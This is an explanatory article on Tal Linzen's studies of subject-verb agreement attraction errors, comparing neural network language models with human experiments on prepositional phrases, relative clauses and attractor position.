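# Tal Linzen's comparisons of agreement attraction errors in neural networks and humans

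## Agreement errors in people and how networks are tested for them

Agreement attraction is the tendency to make a verb agree in number with a noun that is not its subject. The standard example is "the key to the cabinets are on the table". The verb should be "is" because the subject is "key", but speakers sometimes make it agree with the plural "cabinets" right before it. Psychologists have studied these errors systematically since the early 1990s to learn about how people put sentences together. From 2016 on, Tal Linzen and several co-authors asked whether neural networks that process text also make these errors, and whether they do so in the same sentences as people. According to his NYU and Google Research profiles, Linzen teaches linguistics and data science at New York University, where he is an associate professor, and has also worked as a research scientist at Google since 2021.

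### Errors in the laboratory

An English verb has to match its subject in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". People who know this rule still break it, in both speech and print. *Broken Agreement* (Bock and Miller, 1991) opens with an example from a newspaper's survey question, which The New Yorker reprinted: "Efforts to make English the official language is gaining strength".

To get such errors under controlled conditions, Bock and Miller played 40 students recorded preambles, the parts of sentences before the verb, such as "the key to the cabinets". Students repeated each preamble as fast as possible and went straight on to complete the sentence with any ending they liked. Each student heard 32 test preambles scattered among 56 simple filler phrases. Across students, every test item appeared in all four combinations of singular and plural: "the key to the cabinet", "the key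 to the cabinets", "the keys to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinets". In the two mismatched versions, the second noun is an attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject and can cause the verb to agree with it instead.

The 1,280 responses contained 63 agreement errors, or 4.9%. That figure slightly understates how often people make these errors, because more than a third of the responses either garbled the preamble or used a verb like "fell" that has the same form for singular and plural. Among the 800 responses in which an error could show up, the rate was 7.9%. Of the 63 errors, 57 came after preambles with an attractor. Fifty of those had a singular subject and a plural attractor, while seven had a plural subject and a singular attractor, as in "the keys to the cabinet is". The tendency of plural attractors to cause more errors than singular ones is called the number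 asymmetry.

Bock and Miller also lengthened half of the preambles with adjectives ("the key to the ornate Victorian cabinets"). If speakers make agreement errors because they forget the subject's number before they reach the verb, longer preambles should produce more errors. But when the subject was singular and the attractor plural, speakers made 25 errors with short preambles and 25 with long ones. This suggests that attraction involves more than forgetting, although adding only two to four words is not a severe test of memory. The same task also reliably elicits agreement errors in other languages, including Dutch, German, French, Hebrew and Italian (Brehm et al., 2022).

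### Why agreement is a test of structure

A computer program could choose most English verb forms correctly by making each verb agree with the most recent noun. This rule can fail when other nouns come between the subject and the verb, and grammar sets no limit on how many can. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) illustrate the problem in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* with two sentence openings, "the toys of the boy" and "the toys that the boy". The next verb must be plural ("are") after the first, because its subject is "toys", and singular ("likes") after the second, because its subject is "boy". The nouns and their order are identical, so no rule based on noun order alone can get both right. The correct form depends on how the words group into phrases, which linguists draw as a tree. A system that handles such cases reliably must have learned the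 tree or some workable substitute for it.

Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, call number agreement perhaps the oldest test of grammatical competence in neural networks and trace it to work by Jeffrey Elman in 1991.

Linzen's early experiments used long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. An LSTM takes in a sentence one word at a time and maintains a single running state, a list of numbers that it updates after every word. In the simplest network of this recurrent family, the update is

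hᵢ = tanh(W_h hᵢ₋₁ + W_w wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the current word, hᵢ₋₁ is the state before that word, and W_h and W_w are tables of weights adjusted in training. The function tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. An LSTM adds gates that control how much of the old state survives each update, so information from early words fades more slowly. Nothing in this design refers to subjects or phrases, so the grammatical number of "key" can affect the verb only if the state still contains it when the verb is due.

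A transformer avoids this bottleneck by keeping a representation of every earlier word. At each position, it computes how much weight to give each representation when predicting the next word. "Key" therefore stays directly available at the verb, however many words intervene. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) point out in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* that virtually all leading large language models are now transformers. The LSTM results of 2016 to 2018 therefore concern a kind of network no longer used in the leading models.

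### The first results on Wikipedia sentences

Linzen and colleagues built about 1.35 million problems from English Wikipedia. Each was a preamble, the part of a sentence that comes before a present-tense verb. They trained a small LSTM with 50 units on 9% of these preambles to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. A network trained to do this is called a number classifier. They kept 90% of the problems for testing so that rare constructions would appear often enough to measure. The network had no access to spelling, so it could not use the -s on "cabinets" and had to learn from context which words are plural.

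The network made errors on 0.83% of the test problems. The rate was 4.1% with exactly one attractor between subject and verb and rose with each additional one, reaching 17.6% with four. Always answering "singular" would fail 32% of the time. Linzen and colleagues also trained a version that received only the nouns of each preamble, in order. It did well on average, with 4.2% errors, but failed on up to 84% of the sentences with four attractors. The full network evidently used information from the function words between the nouns.

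The network made more errors with relative clauses, which are modifiers with their own verb. With one attractor, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause and 9.9% with one. It rose to 25% when the clause lacked an opening word such as "that", as in "the landmarks this article lists here are".

After testing a network trained explicitly on agreement, Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM as a language model, only to predict the next word. They checked whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. This network erred 6.78% of the time and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A far larger language model from Google, trained on a billion words, erred on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone was not enough to learn agreement.

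That conclusion lasted about two years. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, including Linzen, trained bigger and more carefully tuned LSTMs only on word prediction, in four languages. A network could get the verb right in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" just because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. To rule this out, the group made nonsense versions of every test sentence by replacing each content word with a random one of the same grammatical type. For example, "it presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "it stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". They also gave the Italian sentences to people.

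| | Original sentences, % correct | Nonsense sentences, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| People, Italian | 94.5 | 88.4 |
| LSTM, Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 |
| LSTM, Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 |
| LSTM, Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 |
| LSTM, English | 81.0 | 74.1 |

The English scores come from only 41 original sentences of two difficult types, so they are weak evidence about English in general. The rerun on the 2016 English test set is more informative. The new language model greatly outperformed Google's there and came close to the number classifier. Gulordava and colleagues attributed the improvement to careful tuning but did not establish which differences between the models mattered. Whatever the cause, a network can learn a good deal about agreement from text alone, without marked verbs.

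### What an average conceals

Linzen (2019), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, reports that 95% of the subject-verb dependencies in Wikipedia have no attractor and only 0.25% have three or more. A system could therefore score 95% on ordinary text while getting every dependency with an attractor wrong. Linzen cites a 2018 comparison in which an early attention-only network predicted the average word better than a recurrent one, yet made three times as many agreement errors when four attractors came between the subject and the verb.

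Average accuracy can also hide opposite changes in different sentence types. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed small transformers through training and scored each sentence type separately. Early on, the models preferred "is" to "are" almost everywhere, so their accuracy was very high on singular subjects and very low on plural ones. Then they became sensitive to the word just before the verb. Accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects with no attractor and fell sharply on singular subjects with a plural attractor, while the overall average improved only gradually. Attractors still affect newer models. Studdiford and Misra taught made-up nouns to two small models of the Qwen3-VL family, which handle images as well as text, and found that agreement with the new nouns got worse as the number of attractors rose from zero to three.

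Networks and people both do well overall, and both make agreement errors when a sentence contains an attractor. Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, recognized that similar error rates cannot establish that networks and people process sentences in similar ways. Suppose two systems each fail on one sentence in ten, the first only when the attractor is in a prepositional phrase ("from the rock singers") and the second only when it is in a relative clause ("that promoted the rock singers"). Their error rates match even though they are doing different things, so one has to compare which sentences each system gets wrong.

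Gulordava and colleagues had made an initial comparison in Italian. People chose the right form more often on sentences where the network favoured it more strongly, and the correlation was statistically significant. But the test mixed eight constructions that varied widely in difficulty, so the correlation could have arisen just because some constructions are easier for both people and the network. Experiments in the style of Bock and Miller change one feature of a sentence at a time, so they can separate the effect of that feature from the overall difficulty of the construction.

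### Turning a network's output into behaviour

Those experiments record what people said or how long they took to read a word. A network produces neither, so researchers have to choose a rule for converting its output into something comparable, and their choice affects the result.

The conversion is trivial for a number classifier, like the ones Linzen and Leonard used, because it already outputs "singular" or "plural". Arehalli and Linzen (2024), in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, object that people don't learn this way, since nobody labels verbs as singular or plural for children. They add that training a network only on verb number gives it no incentive to learn the rest of the grammar, some of which may affect agreement.

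A language model gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary, including "is" and "are". The 2016 method compares the two forms and treats the more likely one as the network's answer. This works for testing whether a network has learned the agreement rule, but it ignores how close the two probabilities are. A network that puts 51% of the probability on the right form is counted as never making the error, just like one that puts 99% on it.

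Arehalli and Linzen (2020), in *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All, Agreement Attraction Effects*, therefore introduced what they later named the one-sample method. It treats the relative probabilities of "is" and "are" as the rates at which the network would produce each. After a singular subject,

error rate = P(are) / (P(is) + P(are))

Suppose that after "the key to the cabinets" a language model gives "is" a probability of 0.06 and "are" 0.02. The one-sample method ignores all other words and gives an error rate of 0.02 / 0.08, or 25%. Choosing the more likely form gives "is" every time, so the error rate is zero. If a second preamble shifted the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.03, the one-sample rate would rise to 37.5%, while the other rate would stay at zero. The one-sample method's sensitivity to such shifts matters because many effects in the human experiments are differences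 of a few percentage points. The method also fits how people behave, since a speaker who gets "the key to the cabinets" wrong today may well get it right tomorrow.

The two rules are extremes of one procedure, which draws a verb form at random one or more times, according to the network's relative probabilities, and produces the form drawn most often. The one-sample method uses a single draw. With three draws, the error rate in the invented example falls from 25% to about 16%. As the number of draws grows, the error rate approaches zero and the procedure becomes the likelier-form rule. In their 2024 paper, Arehalli and Linzen suggest that people under time pressure might resemble a single draw and careful proofreaders many draws, though they did not test this. They also acknowledge that under the one-sample method any probability on the wrong form produces errors, and their LSTMs had higher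 error rates than people. It is therefore safer to compare which conditions produce more errors than to compare absolute error rates.

Reading experiments need another conversion, because the experimenter has already chosen the verb and the reader only reacts to it. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word, and the time between presses indicates how hard the word was to process. Attraction shows up here as well. People read the ungrammatical "were" faster in "the key to the cabinets were rusty" than in "the key to the cabinet were rusty", as if the plural noun made the mistake harder to notice. The matching quantity for a network is surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

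surprisal(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₀ … wᵢ₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with probability 1/16 has 4. Halving a probability adds one bit, because −log₂(P/2) = −log₂ P + log₂ 2 = −log₂ P + 1. In the invented example above, "is" has a surprisal of about 4.1 bits and "are" about 5.6. Studies have found that people's reading time increases roughly linearly with surprisal, so a drop in probability from 1/2 to 1/4 should slow a reader by about as much as a drop from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000.

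## The 2018 study: networks fail where people do slightly better

Linzen and Leonard needed sentences for which word-by-word and tree-based accounts of agreement predict different errors. They took these sentences from *Regulating Mental Energy* (1992), in which Kathryn Bock and J. C. Cutting compared attractors in prepositional phrases with attractors in relative clauses.

### Why fewer errors in clauses pointed to trees

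Bock and Cutting had speakers repeat preambles and complete them as full sentences. Half of the preambles had a prepositional phrase ("the editor of the history books"), and the other half had a relative clause ("the editor who rejected the books"). The two versions were equally long.

Bock and Levelt (1994) explain that a relative clause has its own verb and takes more work to process than a phrase, so if speakers just string words together, it should lead to more agreement errors. If they instead build sentences clause by clause, each organized around its own verb, a plural noun in the inner clause belongs with the inner verb and should interfere less with the outer one. In three experiments, speakers made more errors after phrases than after clauses, as the clause-by-clause account predicts.

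In a later explanation that also relies on the tree, a noun's number travels up the branches toward the verb, and attraction happens when a plural from the modifier travels too far and overwrites the subject's number. A relative clause adds branching points, so a plural inside one has further to travel.

Gillespie and Pearlmutter (2013) dispute the finding in *Against Structural Constraints in Subject–Verb Agreement Production*. They point out that the phrases and clauses in the earlier experiments differed in meaning as well as structure, so they wrote preambles that kept the meaning nearly constant, such as "the pizza with the yummy toppings", "the pizza that had the yummy toppings" and "the pizza that included the yummy toppings". In the larger of their two experiments, with 167 students, the error rates for these three types were 7.8%, 9.2% and 6.5% among responses that repeated the preamble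 correctly and used a verb marked for number. The differences were not statistically significant, and Gillespie and Pearlmutter concluded that speakers do not use hierarchical structure to compute agreement. They could not explain the original difference, which Pearlmutter had himself reproduced in 2004. To match humans, a network should therefore show either a modest advantage for relative clauses or no difference.

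### One attractor, in a phrase or a clause

In their first experiment, Linzen and Leonard repeated the comparison with human participants, using a task that networks can also do. Participants read Bock and Cutting's preambles and chose between "is" and "are". A typical preamble was "the demo tape from the popular rock singers", and its relative-clause version was "the demo tape that promoted the rock singers". Each participant saw 32 test preambles and 56 fillers.

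Linzen and Leonard recruited 384 participants online and split them evenly among three levels of time pressure. The first group saw the words flash one at a time, each for a quarter of a second, and then had 1.5 seconds to choose. The second group revealed the words at their own pace but also had 1.5 seconds to choose. The third group saw the whole preamble at once and had no time limit. The researchers suspected that hurried people would rely on word order and make errors like a network's.

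That did not happen. People without a time limit made somewhat fewer errors, but the pattern was much the same in all three groups. Attractors raised the error rate, and plural attractors raised it more than singular ones. The effect of relative clauses was small. Attraction was significantly weaker in clauses than in phrases only in the self-paced version (p = .02, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time; the other two versions gave p = .3 and p = .5). When Linzen and Leonard pooled all three groups and looked only at singular subjects with plural attractors, they again found more errors after phrases than after clauses (p = .02).

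This is weak evidence that relative clauses help people avoid agreement errors. The pooled test includes the self-paced data, so it is not an independent confirmation. The sentences also keep the differences in meaning that Gillespie and Pearlmutter later criticized. But the comparison with networks needs only the weaker claim that relative clauses do not make people much worse, and the three groups' results are consistent with that.

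The networks were LSTMs trained as number classifiers on about 1.27 million preambles from Wikipedia. Linzen and Leonard trained 20 networks with 50 units and 20 with 1,000, each from a different random starting point, and averaged the results within each size. Before training, they removed every sentence whose subject and verb seemed to disagree. The training data therefore contained few agreement errors, if any, so the networks are unlikely to have learned attraction from mistakes in Wikipedia.

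On five of the 32 test items, the networks erred more than 20% of the time even without an attractor. Four contained rare words, whose grammatical number the networks had probably not learned well. The fifth, "the rulers of the roman city - states", has a hyphen that the networks may have treated as the start of a parenthesis. Linzen and Leonard dropped all five. Dropping them is reasonable, since not knowing whether a word is plural is a different failure from picking the wrong subject, but it makes the networks look more accurate. On the remaining 27 items, the networks made no errors without an attractor, whereas people erred about 7% of the time, probably through lapses of attention.

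Like people, the networks made more errors when the sentence contained an attractor, and more with plural attractors than with singular ones. But they made far more errors when the attractor was in a relative clause than when it was in a prepositional phrase, which people do not. Networks 20 times larger showed the same pattern with slightly fewer errors, 24% in their worst condition compared with 30% for the small networks.

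People chose the wrong verb 22.6% of the time when a singular subject had a plural attractor in a relative clause. That is close to the large networks' worst score, so a test with only relative clauses could have made the networks look quite human-like. With prepositional phrases, which were easier for the networks, they made fewer errors than people, and this is partly why their error pattern differs from the human one.

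The number asymmetry is the more surprising of the two shared effects. Psychologists have explained it by proposing that plural nouns carry a special mark that can spread to the subject, while singular nouns, the default, carry none. Nobody built such a mark into the networks. Linzen and Leonard suggest that the asymmetry might emerge from the statistics of the text, perhaps because singular nouns are more common, and they propose testing this by changing the proportion of singular to plural nouns in the training text. The type of network also seems to matter, since in the 2016 study Linzen and colleagues found only a slight asymmetry in their LSTM but a large one in a simpler recurrent network trained on the same task.

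### Two attractors

The 2016 networks had made more errors with each additional attractor. To find out whether people do the same, Linzen and Leonard wrote 36 items with singular subjects, of the form "the bird that ate the worms near the trees". Either noun after "bird" could be singular or plural, and sometimes the adverb "quickly" replaced "the worms", leaving only one noun between subject and verb. Linzen and Leonard excluded 22 of the 144 participants in the self-paced version of the experiment because they did poorly on the fillers.

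People responded only to the first attractor. "The worms" raised their error rate just as much alone as with "the trees", and whether "tree" was singular or plural made no significant difference in any condition. Even with two plural attractors, they made errors only 12.7% of the time, perhaps because the words were more common than in the first experiment.

The large networks also made very few errors when the only attractor was "trees" and more when it was "worms". Unlike people, they did worst when both nouns were plural. Otherwise, the two error patterns look similar, since "worms" has the larger effect in both.

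But "worms" is both closer to the subject than "trees" and right after the start of the relative clause. To separate these two factors, Linzen and Leonard reversed the modifiers, giving preambles like "the bird near the trees that eats the worms". Now "trees" is closer to the subject, while "worms" is still in the relative clause and comes right before the missing verb. The networks' error rate more than doubled, and "trees" still had little effect. So the networks' errors had come from the relative clause rather than from closeness to the subject.

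Linzen and Leonard report no human data for the reversed order. They base their claim that people respond to closeness to the subject on results from the original order and on an experiment by Franck and colleagues (2002), in which the first of two prepositional phrases attracted more strongly. Their summary of the network result as an effect of closeness to the verb is too simple, because "trees" was closer to the verb in the original order and barely had an effect. Nouns in relative clauses led the networks to make errors, and they made more errors when the clause came right before the verb.

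### The rule that relative clauses are short

Linzen and Leonard's explanation, which Linzen and colleagues had already proposed in 2016, is that the networks behave as if relative clauses are usually short. Shortly after the word "that", a network treats the next verb as part of the clause. With each further word, it is more likely to treat the clause as finished and return to the main subject. This is a sensible guess for English, which has no word that marks the end of a relative clause, as Linzen and Baroni note in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020).

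To test this, they varied only the length of the clause:

- the lion that the tigers (ate)
- the lion that the hungry tigers (ate)
- the lion that the extremely hungry tigers (ate)

They had the networks predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural at two points, just before and just after "ate". The past tense "ate" is the same for singular and plural subjects, so it doesn't show which kind either subject is.

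| Point in the sentence | Subject of the next verb | Correct number | Network errors as the clause gets longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before "ate" | tigers | plural | rise |
| After "ate" | lion | singular | fall |

Both trends fit the rule. Before "ate", the clause is still open and the verb should agree with "tigers", but the networks predicted the grammatical number of "lion" more often in the longer versions. After "ate", the clause is complete and the verb should agree with "lion", so the same shift toward "lion" makes the networks right more often.

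Simpler explanations do not fit the results as well. A network that always agreed with the most recent noun would be right every time before "ate", because "tigers" comes right before it. A network that gradually lost track of "lion" should do worse after "ate" as the clause gets longer, but these networks did better. The test is limited, though, because it adds only one or two words and does not show how people would respond to the same change.

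Sentences with this kind of clause are still a difficult test. In their 2026 experiments with transformers, von der Malsburg and Padó found that no model reproduced the full human pattern of attraction in these sentences.

### From errors to representations

Linzen and Leonard concluded that, at least in some respects, the networks' representations of syntax are "fundamentally different from those used by humans". A person who understands the sentence about the lion knows when the clause about the tigers eating is over. Linzen and Leonard argue that the networks have only a gradual expectation that the clause will end soon, without an all-or-nothing boundary.

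The behaviour supports the second half of this argument well. The first half needs more evidence, because a network can make an error either because it lacks a representation or because it fails to use one it has. The 2016 study has some direct evidence on this. Linzen and colleagues recorded the activity of each of the 50 units in their number classifier while it processed "the houses that the man from the office across the street". The next verb should be singular, to agree with "man". The network correctly predicted a singular verb just after "man", but its prediction then drifted to plural.

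One unit followed the same course. It stored whether the relevant subject was singular or plural, reset at "that", and gradually lost the information that the clause was still open. But another unit kept signalling that it was open, and a third stored the fact that "houses" was plural the whole time. The network gave the wrong answer even though its state contained usable information about the clause.

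This evidence comes from one sentence and a few units that the researchers selected as clear examples, in an earlier network than the ones Linzen and Leonard tested. Still, it weakens the inference from "the network makes errors in long clauses" to "the network does not represent the clause". The 2018 experiments show that networks and people arrive at their verbs differently, but not whether the difference lies in what the network stores about the sentence or in how it uses that information to choose a verb.

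People's choices depend on attention and memory as well as on their knowledge of grammar, so two systems with the same grammar could still make different errors. Testing people under three levels of time pressure partly addresses this concern, because hurrying them did not make them behave like the networks.

### The objection to number classifiers

Linzen later questioned whether these were the right networks to compare with people. In 2020, Arehalli and Linzen tested LSTM language models on Bock and Cutting's sentences and found stronger attraction in prepositional phrases, the opposite of the 2018 result. They suggested two reasons. Predicting every word forces a network to learn more varied syntax, including which verbs can come inside a relative clause and which can come after it. It also gives the network one training example per word, while a number classifier gets only one per sentence.

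The first reason is weaker than it looks. Linzen and Leonard picked one verb at random from each training sentence, so their classifiers also had to handle verbs inside and outside relative clauses. But this training did less to encourage learning anything else about those clauses, such as what kinds of words usually end them.

The second reason fits later results better. Arehalli and Linzen (2024) found that language models trained on about a million words of the Wall Street Journal also made more attraction errors in relative clauses, while models trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia showed no difference. If each word counts as one training example, the newspaper models had roughly as many examples as the 2018 classifiers, which had 1.27 million, and the Wikipedia models had more than 60 times as many. This suggests that the excess errors in relative clauses result from too little training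 signal, whatever the task. The comparison is inconclusive, however, because the two sets of text also differ in style.

The objection therefore rules out the broad reading of the 2018 study, that LSTMs in general make more agreement errors with relative clauses than with prepositional phrases. It also bears on whether the short-clause rule applies beyond classifiers. Linzen and Baroni list the rule among the shortcuts of LSTM language models, but Linzen and Leonard demonstrated it in classifiers.

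Even if the objection is right, the classifiers still erred on different sentences from people. Better accuracy would not necessarily make their errors more like people's. Linzen and Leonard mention earlier work in which training a network on full sentence structure reduced its errors in relative clauses, but their own networks already made fewer errors than people with prepositional phrases and would have to make more to match them.

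## The 2020 study and its 2024 rerun: six human experiments simulated

Psychologists have several theories of agreement attraction, and each explains some of the experiments but not others. Arehalli and Linzen wanted a model that makes a prediction for any sentence an experimenter might write. A language model can do this because it accepts any string of words as input. In 2020 they ran LSTM language models on the sentences from six published human experiments. In 2024 they trained new networks and repeated all six simulations, and one of the main results changed.

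### The networks and the six experiments

For the 2020 study, they trained five LSTMs on 80 million words of English Wikipedia. Each had two layers of 650 units, the design Gulordava and colleagues had used. The five differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

In 2024, Arehalli and Linzen added about one million words from the Wall Street Journal to the 80 million from Wikipedia. They also trained five networks on Wikipedia alone and five on the Journal alone to find out how much the training text matters. All of these networks learned only to predict the next word.

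In four of the human experiments, people completed preambles, and Arehalli and Linzen used the one-sample method to get the networks' rates of "is" and "are". The other two experiments measured reading times, which they compared with the networks' surprisal. In 2020 they averaged surprisal over the whole sentence, but in 2024 they measured it at the verb, where a reader can first notice an agreement error. The table shows the 2020 results and those of the 2024 networks trained on both texts.

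| Sample sentences | People | LSTMs, 2020 | LSTMs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the demo tape from / that promoted the rock singers | more attraction with "from" | more with "from" | no difference |
| the threat to the president(s) of the company(s) | "presidents" attracts more | "companies" attracts more | "companies" attracts more |
| if the boy or the girls / the boys or the girl | more plural verbs when the plural noun is last | same direction | same direction, much smaller effect |
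| the gang on / near the motorcycles | more plural verbs after "on" | no difference | no difference |
| the waitress who sat / sat near the girls were unhappy | more attraction with "near" | no difference | no difference |
| the musicians who the reviewer praise / praises so highly | attraction only with the wrong verb | attraction with both, more with the wrong verb | attraction with both, more with the wrong verb |

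### A result that did not repeat

The 2020 language models, unlike the 2018 classifiers, matched people on Bock and Cutting's demo tape sentences. Attraction was stronger in prepositional phrases (p < .005), and plural attractors had a larger effect than singular ones (p < .001). Training on a more natural task seemed to have made the networks' errors more like people's.

The 2024 networks still showed the number asymmetry but no significant difference between phrases and clauses (p = .51). The added newspaper text cannot be the reason, because the networks trained on Wikipedia alone, which had the same design and the same amount of Wikipedia text as the 2020 ones, showed no significant difference either (p = .76). The choice of verb does not explain it either, because Arehalli and Linzen again found no significant difference when they replaced "is" and "are" with 557 other pairs of verb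 forms. The networks trained on the Journal alone made more errors with clauses than with phrases (p < .01), as the 2018 classifiers had.

The 2024 article does not mention that the earlier networks had matched people here, so it does not explain the change. The newer networks seem to have learned Wikipedia less well, which might be part of the reason. The 2020 networks had a perplexity of about 55 on Wikipedia text they had not trained on, compared with about 68 for the 2024 networks trained on Wikipedia alone. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal, so these figures correspond to about 5.8 and 6.1 bits per word. But they come from different samples of text, so the gap may mean little. In 2024 Arehalli and Linzen also replaced a few rare nouns with common ones ("fire-eater" became "performer"), but this change seems too small to matter much.

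The statistics are another reason for caution. The five networks in a batch differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. A low p-value therefore suggests that a sixth network from the same batch would behave similarly, but it is weak evidence of how a new batch would behave. The tests also allowed sentences and networks to differ in their overall error rates but not in how strongly they showed the effect, which tends to make p-values too low.

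The Journal result should be treated with the same caution. Its p-value is no lower than that of the result that failed to repeat, and the difference between phrases and clauses was only about a tenth the size of those networks' overall attraction effect. The Journal networks also had such a small vocabulary that Arehalli and Linzen had to reword the sentences for them. For example, they changed "The demo tape from the popular rock singer" to "the new tape from the popular rock artist".

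In 2020 Arehalli and Linzen counted three of the six human experiments as captured by the networks: the demo tape, "the boy or the girls", and the musicians. Without the main demo tape result, two partial matches remain. The networks reproduced the direction of the "boy or girls" effect but not its size, and they showed attraction in grammatical sentences about the musicians, where people showed none.

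Their interpretation also changed. In 2020 they suggested that LSTMs register clause boundaries but not the finer structure inside a clause. That suggestion depended on the demo tape result. In 2024 they concluded that the networks seem to rely on word order.

### What the training text changes

The Wikipedia networks showed a significant number asymmetry, but the Journal networks did not (p = .28). This difference fits Linzen and Leonard's suggestion that the asymmetry comes from the statistics of the text, though it does not show which statistics matter.

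Arehalli and Linzen expected networks to handle a construction more like humans do if it appeared more often in their training text, so they used an automatic parser to count relevant constructions in each text. Relative clauses attached to a subject appeared 3.4 times per 100 sentences in the Journal and 1.8 times in Wikipedia, yet the Journal networks made more errors with them. The Journal collection had far fewer of these clauses in total, about 1,400 compared with about 9,000 in a sample of just 500,000 Wikipedia sentences. If exposure explains the difference in errors, the total number of examples must matter more than how common they are.

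### Distance in the tree and distance in the string

Franck and colleagues (2002) had people complete preambles such as "the threat to the presidents of the company". "Company" is closer to the verb than "presidents" in word order, but further from it in the syntactic tree, because it is part of a phrase that modifies "presidents". People made more errors when the attractor was in the position of "presidents" than when it was in the position of "company", which suggests that syntactic distance matters more than linear distance.

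The networks did the opposite. In 2020, the last noun's effect was more than three times the middle noun's (regression coefficients of 1.14 and 0.34). In 2024, it was nearly three times as large (0.79 and 0.29), and the networks trained on only one of the two texts gave the same result. This finding deserves more trust than the demo tape result because it held in all four batches of networks.

To isolate the effect of linear distance, Haskell and MacDonald (2005) used questions such as "Can you ask Brenda if the boy or the girls…" and "…if the boys or the girl…". On many analyses of "or", both nouns are equally far from the verb in the syntax tree, so only their order differs. English has no settled rule for these subjects, so neither verb form counts as an error. People chose plural verbs more often when the plural noun came last. The networks showed the same effect, but it was much smaller.

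Word order affected the networks more than it affected people in Franck and colleagues' sentences, but less in Haskell and MacDonald's. The difference between people and networks is therefore not simply that people follow syntactic structure and networks follow word order.

Training text mattered here too, with the Journal networks showing a larger, more humanlike order effect than the Wikipedia networks. Subjects joined by "or" are rarer in the Journal, at 23 per 10,000 sentences compared with 35 in Wikipedia. Arehalli and Linzen suggest that more examples of "or" may teach a network that the order of the two nouns is irrelevant. If so, learning a construction better can make a network less humanlike.

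### How often the networks went wrong

In Bock and Cutting's experiment, people made errors less than 15% of the time even in the hardest condition. The LSTMs in the 2024 rerun often had error rates above 50% when the preamble contained an attractor.

Arehalli and Linzen set this aside because they study differences between conditions, but they acknowledge that whatever lowers the error rate might also change those differences.

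They also suggest that drawing the verb form several times could lower the error rates. This helps only where the correct form is already the more probable one. If a network errs 60% of the time with a single draw, taking the majority of three draws raises the rate to about 65%. Error rates above 50% are therefore due to the networks' probabilities, not just to the one-sample method.

### Two ways to fail at meaning

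Humphreys and Bock (2005) found that people used plural verbs more often after "The gang on the motorcycles" than after "The gang near the motorcycles". "Gang" is grammatically singular in both, but the first phrase suggests several people, each on a separate motorcycle, while the second suggests one group standing next to the motorcycles. The networks showed no significant difference between the two versions in either the 2020 study or the 2024 rerun.

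Parker and An (2018) measured reading times for sentences such as "The waitress who sat the girls unsurprisingly were unhappy about all the noise" and a version with "sat near the girls". In the first version, "the girls" is the object of "sat", and a reader needs it to understand the verb, while in the second it belongs to an optional phrase. Parker and An expected readers to store the object more distinctly in memory and so confuse it less often with the subject. As they predicted, attraction was stronger with "near" in humans, but in the networks it was about equally strong in both versions.

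As with the 2018 classifiers, the networks may have failed here because they lack the relevant information (for instance, that "on" places the gang members on separate motorcycles) or because they have it but don't use it to predict the verb. The verb probabilities alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

In 2020 Arehalli and Linzen proposed a test for the waitress sentences. Researchers could train a simple classifier on the network's internal states to tell required nouns from optional ones. If the classifier succeeded, those states would contain the distinction, and the fault would lie in how the network uses it. Neither paper reports the result of such a test.

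In 2024 they leaned toward missing information as the explanation, at least for the gang example, because a network trained only on text may be unable to learn how people and motorcycles are arranged in space. They explained the waitress example similarly, since a network can predict words without interpreting a sentence as a reader does. But text alone can be enough for the waitress example, because GPT-2, a transformer also trained only on text, did show the difference found in humans.

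### Errors in storing the subject or in finding it again

The sixth experiment was designed to decide between two accounts of what causes attraction. *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (Wagers, Lau and Phillips, 2009) describes both.

In encoding accounts, the error occurs before the reader reaches the verb. In one such account, the plural feature of "cabinets" can spread too far up the syntax tree, so that the reader marks the whole phrase "the key to the cabinets" as plural. The reader then checks the verb correctly, but against the wrong number.

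In retrieval accounts, the reader stores the subject correctly but makes the error when retrieving it. On reaching the verb, the reader searches memory for a noun that fits it. "Are" requires a noun that is both a subject and plural. "Key" is a subject but not plural, and "cabinets" is plural but not a subject. Sometimes the search returns "cabinets", and the reader doesn't notice the error. With "is", "key" fits completely, and a complete match almost always beats a partial one. Readers may run this search at every verb, or only when a verb has an unexpected number. The data of Wagers and colleagues are compatible with both.

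The two accounts make different predictions about grammatical sentences. If attraction happens before the verb, it cannot depend on which verb follows. Each time a reader wrongly marks "the key to the cabinets" as plural, "are" should seem right and "is" should seem wrong. An attractor should therefore make grammatical sentences harder by about as much as it makes ungrammatical ones easier. The retrieval account predicts little or no effect on grammatical sentences.

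Wagers and colleagues tested this with sentences like "The drivers who the runner wave to each morning honk back cheerfully". The incorrect "wave" slowed reading of the next word by 62 milliseconds when the first noun was singular ("driver"), but by only 10 milliseconds when it was plural, which was not statistically significant. With the correct "waves", whether the first noun was singular or plural made no significant difference.

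The attractor's position is also a problem for the version of the encoding account in which number spreads up the tree. "Drivers" is outside the phrase "the runner" and above it in the tree, so its plural would have to spread down to reach the subject.

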